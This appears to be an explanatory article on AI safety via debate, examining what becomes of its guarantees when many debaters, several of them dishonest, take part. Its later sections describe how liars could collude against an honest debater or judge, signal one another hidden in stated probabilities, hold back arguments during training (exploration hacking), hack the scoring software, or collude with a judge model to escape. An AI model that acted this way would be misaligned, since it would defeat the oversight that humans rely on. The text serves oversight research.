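# AI debate with many debaters and several dishonest participants

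## How debate between two AI systems is meant to work

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot work out or even check. Two systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do, the judge picks a winner, and training reinforces the winning behavior. If the rules are right, telling the truth should be the best way to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Debate has since become one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

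Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by considering tasks that are increasingly hard for a person to supervise. For the easiest tasks, such as labelling photographs, the person can show the machine what to do. For harder ones, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success. For harder tasks still, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so a second system has to point it out. But the alleged flaw may not be real, so the criticism needs a reply, which may itself be challenged, and continuing this exchange leads to debate.

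Nearly all the theory concerns exactly two debaters, at least one of them honest. Anyone running a debate among ten systems, several of them dishonest and perhaps colluding, needs to know how much of the theory depends on having only two debaters.

### The rules

The basic game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
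4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

A debater argues for an answer, and the judge is the weaker party who decides. Complexity theorists, who supplied most of the proofs, call them "prover" and "verifier". An honest debater follows the strategy that the protocol prescribes for defending the correct answer. Neither debater has to lie, because the judge is instructed to favour whoever contributed the most true and useful information, and both may compete to do so while arguing for the same answer.

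Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists every consideration, such as beaches, climate and air fares. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. A full justification of the right answer would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch. When both sides argue well, that branch is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about the opening move.

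Debate depends on Alice having a reason to expose Bob, and a zero-sum reward gives her one. It also trains the systems to be persuasive, which can seem perverse. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but concluded that this would make matters worse. The designer has no independent test of honesty, so two debaters who could both win might agree on false statements that sound consistent.

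It also depends on what they call the central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own). They also hope that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, will then come close to such an equilibrium. They proved neither, and they think the central claim has to be tested empirically in each setting.

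"AI safety via debate" reports a first test on handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels that the programs chose to reveal. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate in which the liar had to name its false digit at the start. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the debate. The proofs also rely on making the liar commit early.

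Tests with language models have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems and defended its solutions, with or without a critic to answer it. Adding the critic improved a weaker judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% in one condition and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although chance could more easily explain the drop.

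### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism by asking how many prime numbers there are in a given range. The range from 0 to 15 contains six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims that it contains seven. The judge can only add small numbers and test whether a single number is prime.

Alice has to support her total of seven by stating a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to seven, or the judge will catch her by adding them. The true counts are four and two, so at least one of hers is false. Bob names a half whose count is false, Alice has to split that half the same way, and the process repeats on smaller and smaller ranges.

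| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to 15 being prime. The judge divides 15 by three, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but at each split the count for at least one half would still have been too high, and Bob could have chosen that half. If she had said six and given true counts throughout, the game would have ended on a number she was right about, whichever halves Bob chose.

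Doubling the range adds one round. A debate over 2ⁿ numbers takes n halvings, so about thirty rounds suffice for a billion numbers, and the judge still tests only one of them. The fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes directly takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. The debaters must do this work, because Alice needs the true counts to defend them and Bob needs them to find the false half. The method would fail if Bob could see that the total was wrong but could not feasibly tell which half contained the error. A flawed argument whose flaw the honest debater cannot locate is called an obfuscated argument.

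### How hard a question can a debate settle?

To find out how hard a problem the halving trick can handle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps H takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. An exponential-time program, by contrast, might double its running time with every added symbol. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. Four classes of yes-or-no problem then matter, each containing the one before.

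P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve unaided. Whether a given number is prime is one of them.

NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that such a program can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but anyone given a list of 300 names can check all 44,850 pairs. Whether P and NP are the same class was still an open problem in December 2026.

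PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a program can check the numbers one at a time and keep only a running total. Deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is also in PSPACE.

NEXP is a far larger class, in which a "yes" answer still has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long and may take exponentially long to check. For example, a short program can describe a map with 2ⁿ countries, and the question is whether three colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours. A valid colouring would prove that they are, but it would be too long for any judge to read. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that complexity theorists believe PSPACE and NEXP are different.

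Now add debaters one statement at a time. With no debater, the judge runs H on the question q alone, and the reach is P. If Alice may hand over a message x, the answer is "yes" exactly when there exists an x that makes H accept. That is NP, and x is the list of 300 names. Next let Bob reply with a message y. Alice wins only if she has a message that survives every reply, which gives the condition "there exists x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1". Every further exchange adds another pair of quantifiers, because Alice needs only one good move at each of her turns while she has to be ready for anything at each of Bob's:

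∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that fit this form are exactly those in PSPACE. The proof uses the prime-counting trick again. If Alice claims that a computation that uses little memory but runs for 2ᵏ steps ends in "yes", she states what the memory contains at the halfway point, Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice states the contents at the middle of that half. "There exists" ranges over her midpoints and "for all" over his choices of half. After k rounds they disagree about a single step, and H checks it. Each statement is short because the memory is small. The number of rounds is polynomial because a machine with little memory has only exponentially many states to pass through before it repeats itself.

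In the other direction, a program can work out who wins any such debate by trying every line of play in turn while remembering only the current one. This takes polynomial memory, so any problem these debates can decide is in PSPACE. Together, the two results give DEBATE = PSPACE. The theorem assumes two debaters with opposed goals who both play perfectly. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and do not expect any trainable system to reach all of PSPACE.

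The judge has even less work to do than this suggests. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a question of n bits, the judge has to read only on the order of log n bits of the question and transcript. This holds for everything that a debate can decide efficiently (formally PSPACE/poly, a variant of PSPACE that allows separate help for each length of question). One debater writes out the judge's computation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge reads the address of that step and the few bits around it. This theorem also assumes exactly two debaters.

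### Completeness and soundness

Perfect play by both sides is a strong assumption, and two guarantees from complexity theory require it of only one side. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol as three programs: A, which argues for "yes", B, which argues for "no", and a verifier V. It fixes two probabilities, c above one half and s below it, and requires the following.

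- *Completeness.* If the correct answer is "yes" and A follows the protocol, V accepts with probability at least c, whatever program takes B's place.
- *Soundness.* If the correct answer is "no" and B follows the protocol, V accepts with probability at most s, whatever program takes A's place.

If the protocol involves no randomness, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest debater always wins. Otherwise, the parties can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict to bring the gap between c and s as close to 1 as they like.

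The words "whatever program" mean that the bound has to hold against every possible dishonest opponent. That opponent may have unlimited computing time, know the protocol thoroughly, concede points to set a trap, contradict itself, or have no interest in winning, and the honest debater gets no warning of which kind it will meet. So neither guarantee depends on the payoffs. Payoffs matter to whether training will produce an honest debater. Once there is one, completeness and soundness limit how much a dishonest opponent can affect the verdict, whatever its motives.

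Both guarantees require an honest debater on the correct side. If the correct answer is "no" and both debaters cheat, the soundness guarantee does not apply, and V may well accept. In the older theory of interactive proofs, by contrast, a verifier questions a single untrusted prover and has to be protected from deception without help from an honest party.

### Why the human judge becomes an oracle

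The program H stands in for a person, whose judgement nobody can read as code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step and that both the debaters and the verifier can query. In their motivating example, a language model drafts a law or a contract, and whether a passage is right depends on how people would interpret it. During training, the debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, while the verifier's questions go to actual people. The number of questions the verifier asks therefore measures how much human labour the protocol requires.

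A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Some of the best-known theorems about proofs do not relativise. One of them is IP = PSPACE, which shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE problem by questioning one untrusted prover. The proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "x and y" with xy and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The verifier then tests the prover's claims at random points, where x may be 17. An oracle that answers questions only about zeros and ones cannot help at such a point, and neither can a human judge, so the theorem does not make the second debater unnecessary when the verifier relies on human judgement.

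With a suitable oracle, the theorem IP = PSPACE is itself false. Fortnow describes a 2026 result by Adam Bouland and colleagues, who constructed an oracle relative to which a single prover cannot convince the verifier of everything a quantum computer solves quickly, although all those problems lie inside PSPACE. The proof of a companion theorem, MIP = NEXP, in which a verifier questions several provers who cannot talk to one another, does not relativise either.

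The two-debater game still works when the judge's reasoning is a black box, or oracle, that can be queried but not inspected. In the halving argument, the disputed step may be a question to the oracle, in which case the judge asks the oracle that one question. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so DEBATE = PSPACE relativises, and competition restores the power that the verifier lost when the judge's reasoning could not be inspected. Competing debaters can also reach NEXP if the rules add cross-examination, which means questioning independent copies of a debater that cannot see one another's answers.

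Relativising is close to a minimum requirement for applying these theorems to human judges, but it does not correct the judges' errors. The framework defines the correct answer by the oracle, which here stands for human judgement. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of question, a sound protocol will therefore return their wrong answer.

### Judged debate and consensus debate

Researchers use the phrase "multi-agent debate" for two procedures that have little in common. In judged debate, the kind discussed so far, an outside judge decides between competing claims. In consensus debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and usually vote. Elasky and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. Consensus debate can require the models to negotiate until they agree, or it can let them reason in parallel and vote only at the end. *L-MAD* (2026)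 examines this choice in a comparison of debate structures on legal reasoning.

In consensus debate, the debaters have no outside judge to persuade, and usually none of them gains when another loses. Completeness and soundness don't apply, because they describe a verifier's verdict when one side is honest, and here the debaters reach the verdict themselves. If most of them hold the same wrong answer, a vote will confirm it. So evidence that consensus debate improves a model's accuracy is not evidence that judged debate resists liars, or vice versa.

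In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) direct the models to work together towards agreement, or at least to identify the exact point on which they differ, before a non-expert judge decides. Judges were 62.1% accurate with this method, compared with 49.2% with standard debate. However, the method assumes some good faith from the models, which adversarial debate was designed to work without.

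### Where the number two comes in

Much of the debate procedure does not depend on the number of debaters. The oracle, the polynomial-time judge, the halving of a disputed claim and the final check of one small fact could work with ten debaters as well as with two.

The number of debaters can affect whether they tell the truth. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) proves a theorem for any number n of debaters, in a model with two possible answers. The debaters know the truth and commit to their answers one after another. Each mainly wants the human to choose its answer, shares the credit with everyone who gave the same one, and has a very slight preference for the human being wrong. Truth is slightly easier to support than falsehood. Because every debater adds evidence for its own side in each round, the larger camp wins, and a tie goes to the truth. When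 n is even, all the debaters tell the truth in equilibrium. When n is odd, no tie is possible, so the slight preference for error determines the outcome and they all lie. Adding a third debater to a two-debater model is therefore enough to make them all switch from telling the truth to lying. Real systems are unlikely to follow the model exactly, since it assumes that the human ignores how the debaters selected their evidence and that each debater reasons perfectly about everyone still to speak.

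The game of Irving and colleagues has exactly two debaters, and one's loss is the other's gain, so their interests are fully opposed. The result DEBATE = PSPACE also relies on there being two, since it assigns every "there exists" in a formula to one debater and every "for all" to the other. Self-play assumes a pair as well, because it keeps the debaters evenly matched by having a system debate a copy of itself. The definitions of completeness and soundness also involve two debaters, one honest and the other an arbitrary program.

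## What changes with more debaters, and when a coalition counts as one opponent

The basic definitions extend easily to more debaters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) defines an oversight protocol for any number of provers, who exchange messages with a verifier on a fixed schedule until it outputs a yes or a no, but the protocol it analyses has only two sides. That leaves open whether a theorem about two debaters still holds when one honest debater faces four liars.

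The four may form a coalition, meaning they choose their strategies together for a shared payoff. They can be treated as one opponent if four conditions hold, but each condition can fail in practice.

### Four ways to add debaters

In a two-team debate, each team argues for one of two answers, and its members win or lose together. Gutoski (2010) studied one such arrangement, in which a verifier questions two competing teams of two provers each.

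In a free-for-all, each debater proposes its own answer and the judge picks one. Five debaters might defend five different dates for the same event. The judge cannot tell from the answers alone whether the four who are wrong are rivals or a coalition that does not care which of its wrong answers wins.

Copies of a debater used in cross-examination add voices but not independent participants, because they all aim for the same verdict. *Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lets each side quote the replies of the other side's copies to the judge. The method depends on keeping the copies apart. People can't be copied, so for human debaters Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed teams of two, with one partner leaving the room before the debate begins, but they had not yet tried this.

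Irving and colleagues also considered replacing the debaters at every step. At step n, a new pair, Aliceₙ and Bobₙ, each make one statement, so a debate of ten steps uses twenty agents. The judge reads the whole sequence and names a winner within each pair, which makes each pair's contest a separate zero-sum game. This helps because no agent has to defend another's mistake. If Alice₂ says something false, Alice₇ can admit it and still win her own step, whereas a single Alice who spoke at both steps would have a reason to stand by the error.

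This arrangement makes the judge's job harder, because the judge has to decide whether a statement in the middle of a debate was good. Irving and colleagues compare this to judging a game of Go, where an amateur can easily tell who won but can't say which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game.

Training, which searches for an equilibrium, also becomes harder. If a two-player zero-sum game is small enough to write out as a table, a program can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. With three or more players, the problem belongs to a larger class called PPAD, made up of search problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding a Nash equilibrium between two opposed teams is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even when each team has only two players. These results do not affect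 completeness or soundness.

### How closely can liars coordinate?

Debaters can want the same thing without being able to act together. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) distinguishes three cases for a team facing a single adversary.

- *Shared aims only.* The teammates want the same outcome, but each chooses its strategy separately, and any random choices they make are independent.
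- *Prior agreement.* They settle a joint plan before play starts, which may include shared random choices, and then exchange no messages. *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (2022) calls this ex-ante coordination.
- *Private communication.* They also talk during play, and can tell one another what they have seen.

One of Celli and Gatti's examples, with numbers filled in, shows how far apart the three can be. The adversary secretly picks a number from one to ten. One member of the team, the spy, sees the number but has no move. Three teammates who haven't seen it must each name a number, and the team wins only if all three are right. An adversary who knows the team's habits can avoid any favourite number, so the team has to guess at random. If the teammates guess independently, they win one time in 1,000. If they have agreed to make the same random guess, they win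 one time in ten, and if the spy can talk to them, they always win.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that an ordinary Nash equilibrium does not account for such coordination. With two debaters, it is enough that neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because no joint change could benefit both. Four liars, however, can all gain from a joint change. So even if every Nash equilibrium of a five-way debate were honest, as Irving and colleagues hope for the two-way game, a coalition might still gain by changing strategy together.

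Celli and Gatti note that a team does equally well in all three cases when the game has perfect information, meaning that players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Each teammate can then work out the best move from the current position. A debate in which speakers take turns and everyone reads everything is a game of this kind, so four liars who have planned together gain nothing over four who merely want the same verdict, provided that all of them play perfectly. Real systems don't play perfectly, so a plan may help them. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements to remove any advantage from speaking first, but these also hide information, since each debater has to commit before seeing what the others say.

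When information is hidden, the typical gain from talking may be modest. Celli and Gatti generated random three-player games with 2,048 possible endings. Private communication improved on prior agreement by less than a factor of two on average, although the worst possible case exceeds a factor of 45. Random games probably understate the gain to a dishonest coalition, which would look for the worst case.

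Prior agreement can also give teammates something close to private communication. In the protocol that Holland and colleagues analyse, a debater states a series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can shift each probability slightly to signal something unrelated to the question, with little effect on its chance of winning. The total information it reveals this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues measured the information that reaches the judge, but teammates who had agreed on a code beforehand could presumably read the same signals.

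### The merging argument

Suppose that an honest debater faces a coalition over a yes-or-no claim. The coalition counts as a single dishonest debater if four premises hold:

1. At least one debater is honest.
2. All moves are public.
3. The honest debater can answer every challenge.
4. The verdict depends on the disputed claim and not on the number of voices.

If the correct answer is "no", the honest debater plays B. Suppose four liars argue for "yes", and a single program, A′, contains all four of their strategies. Whenever the coalition has a turn, A′ simulates any private messages among the liars, works out what each would say, and outputs the four statements as one message. The judge ignores the number of voices, so the verdict is the same as in the five-way debate. A′ against B is an ordinary two-party debate, and soundness limits the chance of a wrong "yes" to s whatever program plays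 A, so the coalition's chance is also at most s. If the correct answer is "yes", the coalition plays B and completeness gives the matching result.

Pooling computing power doesn't help the coalition either, because the guarantees of Brown-Cohen and colleagues already hold against an opponent with unlimited computing time.

This is an argument from the definitions and not a published theorem about AI debate, but its main step is familiar from game theory. In *Constraint Logic*, Demaine and Hearn call team games with perfect information "two-player games in disguise", because the players on a team can act as one. For games with hidden information, Celli and Gatti prove that if a team can communicate freely, its game against a single adversary can be converted into a two-player game and solved in time polynomial in the game's size. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in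 Adversarial Team Games* (2023) observes that, with enough communication, a team can guarantee itself exactly what a single player in its place could.

The merging argument only limits the damage that a coalition can do to a debater who is already honest. It doesn't require two debaters to simulate a general many-debater protocol, which Irving and colleagues write that they know of no natural way to do. Many debaters can simulate a two-debater protocol if every Aliceₙ gets the same score. The reverse is harder because a faithful simulation has to preserve each debater's incentives, and merging removes them. Once Alice₂ and Alice₇ share a payoff, Alice₇ no longer has a reason to expose Alice₂.

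A free-for-all needs an extra step because the definitions cover only yes-or-no claims. If five debaters give different answers, the judge can hold a separate debate between each pair, ten in all. The honest debater should win its four debates, so every wrong answer loses at least once. If the chance of a wrong verdict in each of those four is at most 1%, the correct answer will be the only unbeaten one at least 96% of the time, however the liars arrange the results of the other six.

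### Where the argument breaks down

If no debater is honest, neither guarantee applies, however many debaters there are. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one of the two debaters never lies or misleads, and therefore to accept anything on which both agree. Two liars could get any falsehood accepted by agreeing on it. They set this case aside, arguing that it does not affect optimal play. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, the best strategy is still to be honest. They are less sure about training, where a judge who rewards only complete honesty may give two liars no incentive to lie less.

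Adding debaters makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but only if each debater's dishonesty is independent of the others'. If each has a 30% chance of being dishonest, five independent debaters will all be dishonest in about one debate in 400 (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). Five copies of one model that share the same faults will all be dishonest 30% of the time.

A debate with a new pair at each step needs more honest agents than this, because every pair should contain one. If twenty agents each independently have the same 30% chance of being dishonest, a given pair includes an honest agent 91% of the time, but all ten pairs do so only 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰), even though fourteen of the agents are honest on average. Later agents can point out a dishonest pair's errors, unless that pair is the last to speak.

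The premise that all moves are public matters because the honest debater must be able to read every message the judge receives. The liars can message each other privately without invalidating the argument, since the single program A′ would have all of their information anyway. But if each of the four liars could send the judge a private note, the honest debater would have no chance to rebut it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by defining a debate so that all parties can read every message.

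Some protocols deliberately hide information. Cross-examination, for example, works only because the copies cannot compare their answers. Merging the copies into one program would let it remember everything it had said, making the dishonest side stronger than the rules allow. A coalition with a private channel could become just as strong, and a guarantee that relies on separation would not cover it. Demaine and Hearn limit their remark in the same way. Once teammates hold hidden information, as partners in bridge do, a team is no longer equivalent to one player, and the games can become much harder to solve.

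The honest debater must also be able to answer the coalition's arguments. Even a single liar can win with an obfuscated argument. In a physics debate that Barnes and colleagues ran, a researcher playing both sides considered an argument about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. The researcher felt fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. Four liars could prepare four such arguments, and the honest debater would have to search each one for its flaw.

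False alarms create a similar burden once people stop judging the debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that after training, the debate should run without human feedback, and users should trust the first system's output unless the second raises a flaw. With several critics, it takes only one honest critic to flag a wrong answer, but any dishonest critic can also flag a right one. Unless there is a way to determine whether a flag is valid, a coalition that cannot get a false answer accepted could still block every true one.

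### A thousand words for five debaters

Even a debater who could refute every objection may not have enough words to do it. Suppose one honest debater and four liars split 1,000 words equally, so each has 200. If raising an objection takes 25 words and answering one takes 50, the liars can raise 32 objections in total, and the honest debater can answer four. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the 1,000 words.

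| Debaters and division of words | Liars' words | Honest debater's words | Objections | Answers | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest, one liar, equal shares | 500 | 500 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| One honest, four liars, equal shares | 800 | 200 | 32 | 4 | 28 |
| One honest, nine liars, equal shares | 900 | 100 | 36 | 2 | 34 |
| One honest, four liars, divided by side | 500 | 500 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

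Dividing the words by side gives the same figures as a debate between two. The merging argument requires this division because a single debater must be able to play the coalition's joint strategy within the rules, and a single debater would have only 500 words. The division doesn't make the debate a good one, since ten objections still go unanswered. Objecting takes fewer words than answering, and a lone liar would have the same advantage.

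Barnes and colleagues ran into this weakness with only two debaters. In free-form debates, the dishonest side ignored awkward questions and kept returning to its most persuasive points. The debates did not work reliably even with very able judges who spent about an hour on them. Debaters could also seldom define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and the dishonest side took advantage of the vagueness.

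They responded by having the debate continue on one disputed claim at a time and letting the final, narrow dispute decide the result. Under this rule, the coalition in the example would have to rely on just one of its 20 objections, and the honest debater would need only 50 words to answer it.

Dividing words by side also assumes that the judge knows who is on which side. Stated answers don't reliably show this, even in a yes-or-no debate, because a liar can give the correct answer and then defend it badly. If one of the four liars joins the honest debater, the two share 500 words, which leaves the honest debater with 250, enough for five answers. The liar may also concede the decisive point. The guarantees can still apply only if the judge does not hold the honest debater to its partner's concessions.

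### One honest debater or an honest majority?

When the verdict depends on how many debaters support each answer, one honest debater is no longer enough. In a vote among five, four liars who agree on the same wrong answer win, and the correct answer is sure to win only if at least three debaters vote for it. The larger camp can also win without a formal vote, as it does in Sornwanee's model. A judge who found four debaters more convincing than one would have the same effect.

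Barnes and colleagues have the judge accept whatever both debaters agree on. This rule extends to five debaters if all five must agree. A claim they all accept is then true, provided that at least one of them is honest and knows whether it is true. If four accept the claim and one objects, the judge learns only that it is disputed and has to settle it by debate. If at least three of the five were honest and knew the answer, the judge could find it by majority vote, without a debate.

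The two requirements therefore apply to different procedures. One honest debater is required for the two-debater guarantees that still hold when a coalition is merged into one opponent. When a consensus debate ends in a vote, most of the debaters must finish with the right answer, whether they are honest or merely well informed.

Giving debaters equal speaking time can unintentionally raise the number of honest debaters needed. In the example, an answer takes twice as many words as an objection, so the honest debaters need two-thirds of the words to answer everything. With equal shares among five debaters, three honest ones would have 600 words and could answer 12 objections, while the two liars could raise 16. Four honest debaters could answer 16, and the one liar could raise only eight. Equal shares would therefore require four honest debaters out of five, whereas the merging argument requires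 one.

Several honest debaters would also find it harder to organise than a coalition. The liars know who their partners are, but an honest debater may be unable to tell whether another debater who gives the same answer is honest or is a liar waiting to concede. Public moves help because each honest debater can see which objections still lack a good answer and use its words to answer those.

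## Payoffs, coalitions and hidden roles

Whether liars form a coalition depends largely on their payoffs. Zero-sum payoffs rule out a coalition between two debaters, since no deal can benefit both. With three debaters, the payoffs only have to add up to zero across all three, so two can both gain if the third loses enough.

Suppose Alice is honest, while Bob and Carol defend the same false answer. Each liar knows of a flaw in the other's argument and can either expose the flaw or support the argument. The judge is weak enough to accept the false answer if neither liar exposes the other. The invented payoffs below show how the incentives can work.

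| | Carol supports Bob | Carol exposes Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob supports Carol | Alice −2, Bob +1, Carol +1 | Alice +2, Bob −2, Carol 0 |
| Bob exposes Carol | Alice +2, Bob 0, Carol −2 | Alice +2, Bob −1, Carol −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero. If Carol supports Bob, he gets 1 by supporting her and 0 by exposing her, so he supports her, and the same holds for Carol. Mutual support is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Mutual exposure is one too, since a liar who alone stopped exposing the other would drop from −1 to −2. But each liar gets two points more under mutual support than under mutual exposure, and Alice loses the four points they gain. The liars can reach mutual support without a secret channel, as long as each expects the other's support.

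Alice's interests are still fully opposed to the combined interests of Bob and Carol, so the merging argument can treat Bob and Carol as one opponent. However, Bob no longer has a reason to expose Carol.

### Three ways to score a debate

Under team scoring, all the debaters on a side win or lose together, so Bob and Carol never have a reason to expose each other. But if the designer assigns a liar to the true side, a liar that cares about its score gains nothing by conceding the decisive point.

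Under winner-takes-all scoring, the judge names one debater, who receives the whole prize. Bob and Carol may still support each other, even though only one of them can win. Suppose that when they do, the judge picks one of the two at random, so each wins half the time. If Carol exposes Bob, the judge has to choose between Carol and Alice. Carol therefore gains from exposing Bob only if she would beat Alice more than half the time. The more often honest debaters win two-person debates, the less reason Carol has to expose Bob.

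Repeated debates can strengthen the agreement between Bob and Carol. Irving and colleagues argue that remembering past debates does not change optimal play because the game is zero-sum, but this argument holds only for two players. With three players, Bob and Carol can take turns winning, and each can punish the other for breaking the agreement.

Winner-takes-all scoring also encourages gambling. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight, because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. Irving and colleagues expect a losing debater to gamble too, and it might search for a subtle argument with some chance of success but might also lie. Each of eight evenly matched debaters expects to lose seven times out of eight, so the temptation to gamble should be greater than in a debate between two. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge award any score between −1 and 1, so that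 a debater is penalised for a gamble that worsens its average result. The judge then has to supply more information than the name of a winner.

Pairwise scoring, which Irving and colleagues proposed for debates with new agents at each step, treats each pair of debaters as a separate zero-sum contest. If eight debaters form four pairs and only one debater is honest, three of the pairs contain only liars. The proportion is the same if every debater faces every other, since 21 of the 28 contests are then between liars.

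When two liars are paired, each still has a reason to expose the other if it cares only about its own score. Liars in a coalition with a shared payoff have no such reason, because the two scores cancel out whatever they say. The six liars in the three pairs therefore cannot change the coalition's total through their own scores. If the judge reads all the statements together, those six can use everything they say to support the seventh liar, who faces the honest debater.

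Training such a group is also harder. Irving and colleagues note that games with more than two players belong to the class PPAD, and that the most impressive training results came from two-player zero-sum self-play, although methods for larger groups exist. They still thought pairwise debate might be stronger than debate between two, if people could solve the problems of judging and training it.

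### When every debater is dishonest

If no debater is honest, completeness and soundness offer no protection, and only the payoffs discourage collusion. In a zero-sum game, the debaters cannot all gain at once, however many there are. If seven of eight gain, the eighth loses and has a reason to expose them. All of them can collude only if the payoffs are not really zero-sum, the debaters want something besides their scores, or training stopped before they learned to expose one another.

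Irving and colleagues rejected a reward for joint honesty because debaters who can both win can agree on the same lies. A capable system might also change the payoffs itself by hacking the debate software so that both debaters win from then on. The other debater could win by reporting the attempt, but Irving and colleagues were uneasy about relying on this. They think a system is probably unstable if it is safe only because its debaters have been honest so far and debate could not correct a sudden large defection.

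Experiments usually assume that debaters do not collude. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the abilities of the overseer and the system it oversees. In their debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly better at misleading them. They acknowledge that the game assumes both debaters oppose each other faithfully, whereas advanced systems "might collaborate to deceive the judge". They did not study collusion, so their results apply only to debaters who really compete.

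The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set out in 2025 what training would have to achieve. It sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the game.
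2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting above ε.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

Two debaters who have tacitly stopped exposing each other are not at an equilibrium, because either could score more by exposing the other. The first claim therefore rules out this kind of collusion if training reaches an equilibrium. But training reinforces only the arguments that debaters try, so the collusion can persist if they hold back certain counterarguments.

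UK AISI calls this exploration hacking. The safety case requires evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards this way, and the team does not yet know how to get it. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence she had not left better strategies untried. But the test could mislead if Bob also holds back during the extra training.

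In the comments on the sketch, one reader objected that a full solution to exploration hacking would make an AI reveal any knowledge that people can verify, which might be no easier than solving alignment as a whole. Another feared that the debaters and the model simulating the human judge would collude to escape. The sketch considers a simulated judge that misrepresents human judgement, and proposes evidence that the judge model lacks the capabilities for such a scheme. Its authors conceded to the second reader that the fourth claim, about limited stakes, was the weakest part.

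The safety case concerns two debaters. Its equilibrium rules out only gains that one debater could make alone, so it would allow Bob and Carol to support each other. To cover larger debates, the first claim would have to be that no group of debaters can gain by changing policy together.

### Does the judge have to decide well between liars?

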